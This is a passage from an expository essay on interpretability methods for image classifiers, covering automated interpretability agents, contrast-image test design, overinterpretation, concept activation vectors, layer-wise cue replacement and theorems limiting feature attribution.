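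Agents like MAIA are still used. *AnyBottle* (2026) describes a version that labels visual concepts using small local models and has to reach a conclusion after 25 rounds. A more capable language model would probably propose better hypotheses than SAIA's 2024 model, but it wouldn't fix the stopping rule or the pictures. Shaham and colleagues found that MAIA's descriptions improved when they replaced only its image generator with a better one.

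*UNMASK* (2026), a system for testing text classifiers, requires its language model to accompany each hypothesis with a short program that checks whether a text has the suspected feature. Such programs would be useful for images too, because an agent could use them to check its own edits, for example by counting brown pixels.

### CLIP and YOLOv8

Li and colleagues also ran SAIA on two widely used networks, CLIP and YOLOv8, for which the correct answers are not known. They used CLIP to score how well an image matches a text such as "a picture of a scientist", and YOLOv8, a convolutional network, to detect objects for self-driving cars. After SAIA had reached its conclusions, Li and colleagues collected real images with and without each reported feature and compared the average scores.

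| Network and target | Feature that SAIA reported | Generated images, with / without | Real images, with / without |
|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP, teacher | Classroom | 0.22 / 0.17 | 0.25 / 0.23 |
| CLIP, scientist | Traditional laboratory | 0.22 / 0.16 | 0.21 / 0.17 |
| YOLOv8, biker | Seen from behind or at 45 degrees | 0.35 / 0.32 | 0.18 / 0.03 |
| YOLOv8, pedestrian | Crosswalk | 0.54 / 0.33 | 0.49 / 0.07 |

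Every difference is in the direction SAIA predicted, which Li and colleagues regard as strong support. However, some of the differences are small. For wine glasses, another CLIP target, the averages for real images were 0.21 and 0.20. The paper doesn't report how much the scores varied between images.

In the biker result, the difference was only 0.03 in generated images but 0.15 in real ones, so the two groups of real photographs may also have differed in something other than the angle. Similarly, pedestrians away from a crosswalk may be further from the camera or partly hidden behind parked cars. Editing the crosswalk out of the same photographs would be a better test.

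The findings about CLIP are more plausible but less surprising. A teacher in a park looks like anyone else there, so a classroom is some of the best evidence that a person is a teacher. CLIP may rely on the classroom without making a mistake that a person would avoid.

The poster by Li and colleagues describes what YOLOv8 relies on for pedestrians as "side-view walking poses in urban crossing contexts", which is more detailed than "crosswalk". Three images that fit the description scored 0.87, 0.76 and 0.74, and three that didn't scored 0.45, 0.38 and 0.0. Given those scores, the network could be relying on the pose, the crossing, the city street or some combination. To separate the effect of pose from that of the crossing, a tester would need pictures of people walking and standing, seen from the side and from the front, both at crossings and elsewhere on the same street.

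## When several concepts fit the same behaviour

More pictures could rule out some explanations of YOLOv8's pedestrian scores, but others would remain, including some that nobody has thought of. According to a long-standing philosophical argument, no set of answers, however large, fits only one concept.

### Rules that fit a finite test

Many different rules can fit the same observed behaviour, even for tiny images. There are 2⁹ = 512 black-and-white images of three pixels by three, and a rule for the answer "coffee cup" assigns yes or no to each. After a tester has tried 500 of them, 12 remain, so 2¹² = 4,096 different rules agree with every answer so far. For colour photographs, the number of remaining rules is vastly larger.

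Most of these rules are absurd, such as "brown, except in these seven photographs". A tester can reasonably prefer a simpler rule, though the answers themselves don't justify that preference.

The problem is more serious when two simple concepts always occur together in the test images. If every brown cup stands on a wooden table and no other cup does, testing on ten thousand more photographs of the same kind won't show whether the classifier relies on "brown" or "on a wooden table".

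Training labels can also fit more than one concept. *Shaping & Monitoring Models through their Internal Representations* (2026) studies bird pictures whose labels can't indicate whether a network should rely on the bird or the background, and tests whether the network's internal representations can supply this information.

### A poor list and a shiny tube

Räz applies two philosophical arguments to methods that match parts of a network with named concepts. Both also apply to behavioural tests.

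Bas van Fraassen pointed out that the best explanation on a list may still be false, because the true one may not be on the list. The test at the start, which used four photographs to separate five hypotheses, has this weakness. If brown decides the answer, the classifier answers "coffee cup" for the brown mug and for none of the three white vessels. A classifier that responds to any dark vessel would give the same four answers, but the tester would conclude that it relies on brown because "dark" was not among the five hypotheses.

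The other argument is W. V. Quine's indeterminacy of reference. In Quine's well-known example, a linguist hears someone say "gavagai" as a rabbit runs past. The word may mean "rabbit", but it could also mean "attached part of a rabbit", and pointing can't settle the question because anyone who points at one also points at the other. Räz argues that the same problem arises when a person names the part of an image that a network responds to. His plane example illustrates this, since the network may detect the plane as a shiny tube with horizontal bars.

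Photographs can separate Räz's two candidates once someone has thought of the tube, because a chrome towel rail is a shiny tube with horizontal bars and not a plane. No photograph can separate Quine's, since every rabbit has attached rabbit parts. Räz's example is therefore closer to van Fraassen's problem than to Quine's.

Räz suggests two partial remedies. One is to test on synthetic images in which every part has a label. The other is to use several imperfect methods and trust a concept more if they all find it. He considers two methods independent if they work in different ways, but such methods can still be limited to the same list of candidate concepts. If a person who recolours mugs and an agent that generates pictures both consider brown but not dark, their agreement adds little evidence that the classifier relies on brown rather than dark.

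### The same feature under another description

Some rival descriptions can't be separated by any image. Reimers and colleagues give the example of a network that computes its output from x³. One could say that it uses x³ or that it uses x, and they argue that no method can or should choose between the two. They make the point with examples, but the general reason is short. Suppose the score is f(X), and Z = g(X) is another description of the feature, from which X can always be recovered. Then

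score = f(X) = f(g⁻¹(Z)),

so the score depends on Z just as much as on X. A cup's brightness, on a scale from 0 to 1, and its darkness, defined as 1 − brightness, are related in this way. It makes no difference which of them the tester reports.

Sometimes two features are interchangeable only in the test images. If every photograph shows the same mug from the same angle, its height might always be 1.2 times its width, so either can be calculated from the other. This would no longer work if the images also included a mug that was taller for its width.

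Redescribing two features at once causes a further problem. Suppose a classifier answers "coffee cup" exactly when a cup has a handle. We can call a cup "matched" if it is brown with a handle, or not brown and without one. A cup's colour and whether it is matched together determine whether it has a handle, so these two features contain the same information as colour and handle. If a brown cup with a handle becomes white but stays matched, it must lose its handle, so the classifier's answer changes. By the definition of reliance used so far, the classifier therefore relies on brown, even though its answer depends only on the handle.

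If the tester holds the handle fixed instead, recolouring the cup doesn't change the classifier's output, so the tester concludes that the classifier doesn't rely on brown. The classifier behaves the same way in both cases, but the conclusions differ because the tester holds different properties of the image fixed. This is rarely a problem in practice, since repainting a mug leaves its handle in place and nobody has a reason to hold "matched" fixed. But reliance is always relative to what the tester holds fixed, so a report should describe the edit as well as name the concept.

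### Images on which the rivals disagree

A tester can separate the remaining candidates by making images for which they predict different answers. Suppose three candidates remain: the vessel is brown, the vessel is dark, or the vessel stands on a wooden table. Because a brown mug is also dark, only six of the eight combinations are possible. The accompanying table shows the answer each candidate predicts for mugs of the same shape if the classifier relies on that candidate alone.

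| Picture | Brown | Dark | On wood | Pairs it separates |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Brown mug on a wooden table | yes | yes | yes | none |
| Brown mug on a white cloth | yes | yes | no | brown/wood, dark/wood |
| Dark blue mug on a wooden table | no | yes | yes | brown/dark, brown/wood |
| Dark blue mug on a white cloth | no | yes | no | brown/dark, dark/wood |
| White mug on a wooden table | no | no | yes | brown/wood, dark/wood |
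| White mug on a white cloth | no | no | no | none |

Two kinds of picture are enough to tell brown, dark and wood apart if the tester chooses them well. With the brown mug and the dark blue mug, both on a white cloth, a classifier that relies on brown should output yes only for the brown mug, one that relies on dark should output yes for both, and one that relies on wood should output yes for neither. The brown mug on a cloth and the white mug on wood would be a poor choice, because brown and dark predict the same output for each picture.

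Separating k candidates takes at least log₂ k kinds of picture, since n yes-or-no answers can distinguish at most 2ⁿ candidates. Twenty well-chosen kinds could in principle separate over a million. If every pair of candidates can be separated by some kind of picture, k − 1 kinds are always enough, because each can be chosen to separate at least one more candidate from the rest.

The classifier may also combine the three features. The six rows allow 2⁶ = 64 patterns of yes and no, and a tester who runs all six kinds of picture can tell which pattern the classifier follows. For example, if it gives the answer only for the first row, it requires both brown and wood.

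*Deciphering Shortcut Learning from an Evolutionary Game Theory Perspective* (2026) uses this idea to define a shortcut. It compares two features by how a model performs on samples where they conflict, such as digits whose colour indicates one class and whose shape indicates another.

The tester can always find more candidate concepts. A dark blue mug on a white cloth also contrasts strongly with its background, so a classifier that responds to contrast could seem to respond to darkness. Putting the mug on a black cloth would separate the two. Wood is usually brown, so the tester might also need a table of grey-painted wood and another of brown plastic. Each new candidate requires only one or two more kinds of picture. As the tests accumulate, the remaining concepts all fit the classifier's behaviour over a wider range of images, so the choice between them matters less.

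### Rivals that never disagree

If two concepts agree on every possible grid of pixels, describing the classifier with either one implies the same answers for every image, even strange ones that nobody has made yet. The tester can use the more familiar word.

The difference may still matter for other purposes. Two networks can give identical scores for every image but compute them differently, and further training could then change them in different ways. We can't predict this by testing their present behaviour.

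Much more often, two concepts agree on ordinary photographs and disagree on unusual ones. In photographs from an airport, "plane" and "shiny tube with horizontal bars" may always apply to the same images. The difference then has no effect as long as the classifier is used only at the airport, but it would matter in a warehouse full of pipes. A claim that two concepts are equivalent therefore needs a stated range of images, as do claims about necessity and sufficiency.

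Images that separate such concepts are by definition unusual, so the classifier may respond to what makes them strange, such as a pasted mug floating above its table. *Probing the Probes* (Lysnæs-Larsen, Eggen and Strümke, 2025) cites evidence that convolutional networks process synthetic images differently from natural ones. A result from a very artificial image applies directly only to images of that sort, though not every edited photograph is misleading.

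It helps to create the same contrast in several ways. To separate brown from dark, the tester can photograph a dark blue mug, recolour a photo of a brown one to dark blue, and render a third dark blue mug on a computer. The first picture is unedited and the other two are unnatural in different ways, so if the classifier gives the same answer for all three, an editing trace is unlikely to be the reason.

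### Features that nobody has a word for

The right feature may be missing from the tester's list because it isn't a human concept. Carter, Jain and colleagues (2020) provide the best-known evidence in *Overinterpretation reveals image classification model pathologies*. They studied three convolutional networks trained on CIFAR-10, a collection of 32-by-32-pixel photographs in ten classes. For each photograph, a program repeatedly blanked out the pixel whose removal lowered the network's confidence least, until only 5% of the pixels were left, or about 51 out of 1,024.

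They then ran the original networks on these remnants and trained new networks on remnants alone. For comparison, they did the same with 5% of the pixels chosen at random. The table gives the percentage of test images classified correctly.

| Network | Original, full images | Original, selected 5% | Original, random 5% | Retrained on selected 5% | Retrained on random 5% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
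| ResNet20 | 92.5 | 92.5 | 10.0 | 92.5 | 50.3 |
| ResNet18 | 95.2 | 94.8 | 10.1 | 95.0 | 51.3 |
| VGG16 | 93.7 | 93.3 | 10.0 | 92.6 | 53.7 |

The original networks were slightly more confident about the selected pixels than about the full photographs. Four people classified 100 of these reduced images with an average accuracy of 19.2%, compared with 10% for guessing. Carter and colleagues call it overinterpretation when a classifier is highly confident in a class based on pixels that look meaningless to people.

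They found something similar on ImageNet with a larger network, Inception v3, which needed on average only 9% of a photograph's pixels to reach 90% confidence. Those pixels were often near the border. They were concentrated on the plate's shape and the table for a pizza, and in the sky for a traffic light.

The retraining experiment is less convincing than it looks as evidence that the selected pixels contain real patterns in the dataset, because the program chose those pixels using the original network's answer for the full photograph. A new network could therefore learn to read that answer from the pixels' positions, which would explain why the retrained networks came so close to the originals' accuracy. The random pixels don't have this problem, and they still allowed about 50% accuracy, so even 51 scattered pixels contain a good deal of information about the class.

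It is also unclear whether the networks rely on these pixels when given the whole photograph. One ResNet18 classified its own selected pixels with 94.8% accuracy, but another ResNet18, trained separately, reached only 25.8% on the same pixels. Carter and colleagues conclude that many different patterns are good enough for this task. Alternatively, the search may have found, among an enormous number of subsets, ones that suited the particular way one network responds to nearly blank images. A tester could investigate by blanking only the selected pixels in the full photograph. A large drop in the score would show that the network relies on them there too, but a small drop could mean that other pixels are enough.

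Kelly, Chanchal and Blake (2025), in *I Am Big, You Are Little; I Am Right, You Are Wrong*, used ReX, the program that searches for small sufficient parts, on 15 networks and 1,000 ImageNet photographs. The average part ranged from 5% of the image for one modern convolutional network to 25% for an older one. The parts also differed between network designs. Between the best networks of each design, the average overlap was 0.14 to 0.30, where 0 means no shared pixels and 1 means identical parts.

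Inception v3 needed 24% of the image in Kelly and colleagues' study, compared with 9% in the earlier study by Carter and colleagues. The earlier figure is lower even though Carter and colleagues required 90% confidence, while Kelly and colleagues required only the same top label. The two studies also searched and selected photographs differently, so their figures aren't directly comparable.

The two studies also report opposite results for misclassified images. Carter and colleagues found that these images had smaller sufficient subsets than correctly classified ones, and saw this as a sign that overinterpretation causes mistakes. Kelly and colleagues found that they had larger sufficient subsets, by about 2.6 percentage points of the image's area. They suggest that very small subsets may indicate overfitting, but acknowledge that a network can have small subsets only if it handles mostly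 blank images well. A small subset could therefore be a sign of robustness.

Blank surroundings don't seem to explain everything. *What Pixels Are Enough?* (2026) kept 10% of each photograph and filled in the rest with natural-looking content. Two attention-based networks still gave the target class average probabilities of 74% and 76%. But the filling may have restored some of the object, just as the generator kept drawing smiling mouths.

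Behavioural tests can check whether a classifier relies on a feature even if the feature has no name. Such a test requires a way to change the feature, and a short program or a picture can specify the feature as well as a word can. In the box-and-cross experiment, nobody had a name for the pattern the network used, but a drawing of six pixels described it exactly.

### Concept activation vectors

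If behaviour leaves several candidates, it seems natural to look inside the network for the concept itself. A common way to do this uses a concept activation vector, a direction in the network's activations that is supposed to represent a concept. For "brown", a researcher would proceed as follows:

1. Collect images that contain brown and images that don't.
2. Run the network on all of them and record the activations in one layer.
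3. Train a linear classifier to separate the two groups of activations. The concept activation vector, v, is the direction at right angles to the boundary.
4. For each test image, calculate whether a small step along v would raise the score for "coffee cup". This is the dot product of v with the gradient, which gives the rate at which the score changes with each activation.

TCAV gave colour the maximum score in the coloured-bars experiment. Its score is the share of images for which the result of the last step is positive, and a direction unrelated to the label should score about 50%.

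The first step is the weak point, because the researcher again defines the concept by a set of examples, and the vector may represent anything those examples have in common. Lysnæs-Larsen and colleagues tested how often this happens, using a ResNet50 and 148 kinds of object. For each object, such as a horse, they trained an ordinary probe on 50 images with horses and 50 without. They then collected 50 images without horses that the probe had wrongly classified as "horse". They used these as the positive examples for a second probe, so its training data contained no picture of a horse labelled "horse".

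The second probes still recognised the real concepts with 74% accuracy on average, compared with 81% for the ordinary ones. Guessing would give 50%, so they kept about three quarters of the ordinary probes' advantage over guessing. The average cosine similarity between the two directions was 0.62, where 1 means identical and 0 means unrelated, compared with 0.44 between the directions for "sink" and "toilet". Visualisations of the ordinary "car" direction showed roads and vegetation as well as cars, and the one for "building" often responded to the upper corners of the image, perhaps because they usually contain sky.

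Some of this similarity was unavoidable, because the second probe's training images were selected using the first probe. The false positives may also have contained things that really resemble the concept, such as a lorry's wheels for "car". The experiment still shows that high accuracy is poor evidence that a probe has found the intended concept, but because of these two problems it doesn't show that three quarters of a probe's success comes from the background. The directions did have some meaning, since a step along the "dog" direction raised the scores for dog breeds about 70% of the time.

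Researchers who look inside the network therefore still face Räz's problem. To find out whether a vector represents brown or dark, they need images of dark blue mugs, just as a behavioural tester does.

In at least one comparison, changing the image also gave more reliable results. *Hide and Seek* (2026) planted a shortcut in the training data at eleven rates from 0% to 100%, so that networks trained at higher rates relied less on the real concepts. A method that hides concepts in the input tracked this decline on two collections of photographs, with correlations of 0.85 and 0.82. PCBM instead predicts labels from concepts it reads from a network's activations, and none of the three versions tested tracked the decline reliably on both collections.

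### Replacing a cue layer by layer

A different kind of internal experiment changes activations instead of reading them. Wang and Lu (2026), in *Inference Dynamics*, start with a cue that they already know the network relies on, such as the background behind a bird. They run the network on the original image and on a copy without the cue, and keep the pair only if removing the cue lowers the score by more than a set amount. Then they run the original again. This time, at one layer, they replace the activations at the cue's location with those from the copy, and let the remaining layers finish. The result is

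withdrawability = (original score − score after replacement) / (original score − score without the cue).

Suppose the raw score for "coffee cup" is 9 with a saucer and 5 without one. If replacing the saucer's activations at an early layer lowers the score to 6, withdrawability is (9 − 6) / (9 − 5) = 0.75. If the same replacement at a late layer lowers the score only to 8.8, withdrawability is 0.05.

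Wang and Lu also measured how much of the difference between the two runs was still at the cue's original location. For a ResNet-50, they found the following:

| | Birds on land or water | Cars in city or country |
|---|---|---|
| Difference spread out before withdrawability fell | 84.7% of pairs | 79.6% of pairs |
| Withdrawability fell and stayed low | 90.8% of pairs | 86.2% of pairs |
| Typical depth at which this happened | 61% of the way through | 66% of the way through |

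The last stage is called "evidence lock-in", which means only that replacing activations at the cue's original location no longer removes the cue's effect. This is expected in a convolutional network, because each filter combines neighbouring positions and so passes information about the background to the positions that cover the bird. The paper's subtitle, which describes classifiers that keep using cues after their removal, is easy to misread, because the network can't use a cue that was never in the image.

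These experiments give no more evidence about which concept a classifier relies on than removing the cue from the image does. They use that removal to select the pairs and as the denominator of the formula, so a bad edit would distort their results too. If the edit changed brown and dark together, every layer's result would apply equally to both. The experiments also require someone to name the cue and mark its location first.

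They do add information about where to intervene to fix a classifier. Wang and Lu trained a small module to replace the cue's activations at a layer chosen for each image. This raised accuracy on the hardest combination of bird and background from 75.8% to 93.8%, averaged over a ResNet-50 and an attention-based network. Removing the cue from the image raised it only to 85.7%. On pictures where the background matched the bird, the module lowered accuracy from 98.1% to 97.2%, while removing the cue lowered it to 93.0%.

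### What the proofs about attribution cover

Another way to avoid making many edited images is to use a feature attribution method, which gives each feature of one image a number for its contribution to the score. SHAP and Integrated Gradients are two of the most popular. Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022), in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution*, prove that these numbers can be useless for predicting what happens when a feature changes. The theorem covers every method with two properties:

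- Completeness: the numbers for all the features add up to the difference between this image's score and the average score on some baseline, such as an all-black image.
- Linearity: if the score is a sum of separate functions, one for each feature, then each feature gets the number it would get if its own function were the whole model.

An invented example with one feature, brightness, shows the problem. Classifier A's score rises from 0.2 at brightness 0 to 0.8 at brightness 0.4, then stays flat. Classifier B's score is 0.2 + brightness, up to a brightness of 0.8. Both give an image of brightness 0.6 a score of 0.8. With a black baseline, completeness requires an attribution of 0.8 − 0.2 = 0.6 in both cases. But making the image slightly brighter raises B's score and not A's.

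The theorem generalises this to many features. Suppose someone uses only the attribution for one image to decide whether the score changes when a feature changes a little. Sensitivity is the chance of correctly detecting a change, and specificity is the chance of correctly reporting none, each for the least favourable model. Then

specificity ≤ 1 − sensitivity,

which is no better than tossing a coin.

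This is a worst-case result: every such decision rule fails on some models, though SHAP can still be right about others. The result requires a class of models flexible enough to include certain functions made of straight pieces, as neural networks usually are, and a baseline that extends beyond the small range of changes in question. It doesn't cover plain gradients, which Bilodeau and colleagues show can be used to answer the question perfectly if the change is small enough.

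They also tested trained networks to see whether the problem occurs in practice. On three image collections, SHAP, Integrated Gradients, gradients and two related methods did about as well as random guessing. The features in these tests were single pixels, so the results don't directly measure how well attribution works for a concept such as "handle".

*The Attribution Impossibility* (2026) gives a machine-checked proof that no ranking of features that tend to occur together can be faithful, stable and complete at once. If brown and dark nearly always occur together, one accurate classifier may rely more on brown and another more on dark. A ranking that puts the two features in the same order for both classifiers must then be wrong about one of the classifiers. This rules out a single ranking for all equally good classifiers, but a tester can still find out which feature a particular classifier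 relies on more.

Neither result limits tests that change the feature and run the classifier again. Bilodeau and colleagues prove that such tests work, provided that the score can't change too fast. Let L be the most the score can change per unit of the feature, δ the range of changes to check, and ε the smallest effect that matters. Testing n random values in that range never raises a false alarm, and it detects a real effect with a probability of at least

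1 − (1 − 2ε / (Lδ))ⁿ.

With L = 1, δ = 0.05 and ε = 0.01, the fraction is 0.4, and five runs detect the effect at least 92% of the time (1 − 0.6⁵). The number of runs needed rises steeply when several features must change together. Bilodeau and colleagues calculate that testing ten pixels of a watermark would take roughly 20,000 runs for a detection rate above 90%. A computer can easily do that many runs and set a pixel to any exact value. Making a mug browner without also making it darker is harder, and the theorem doesn't show how to do it.
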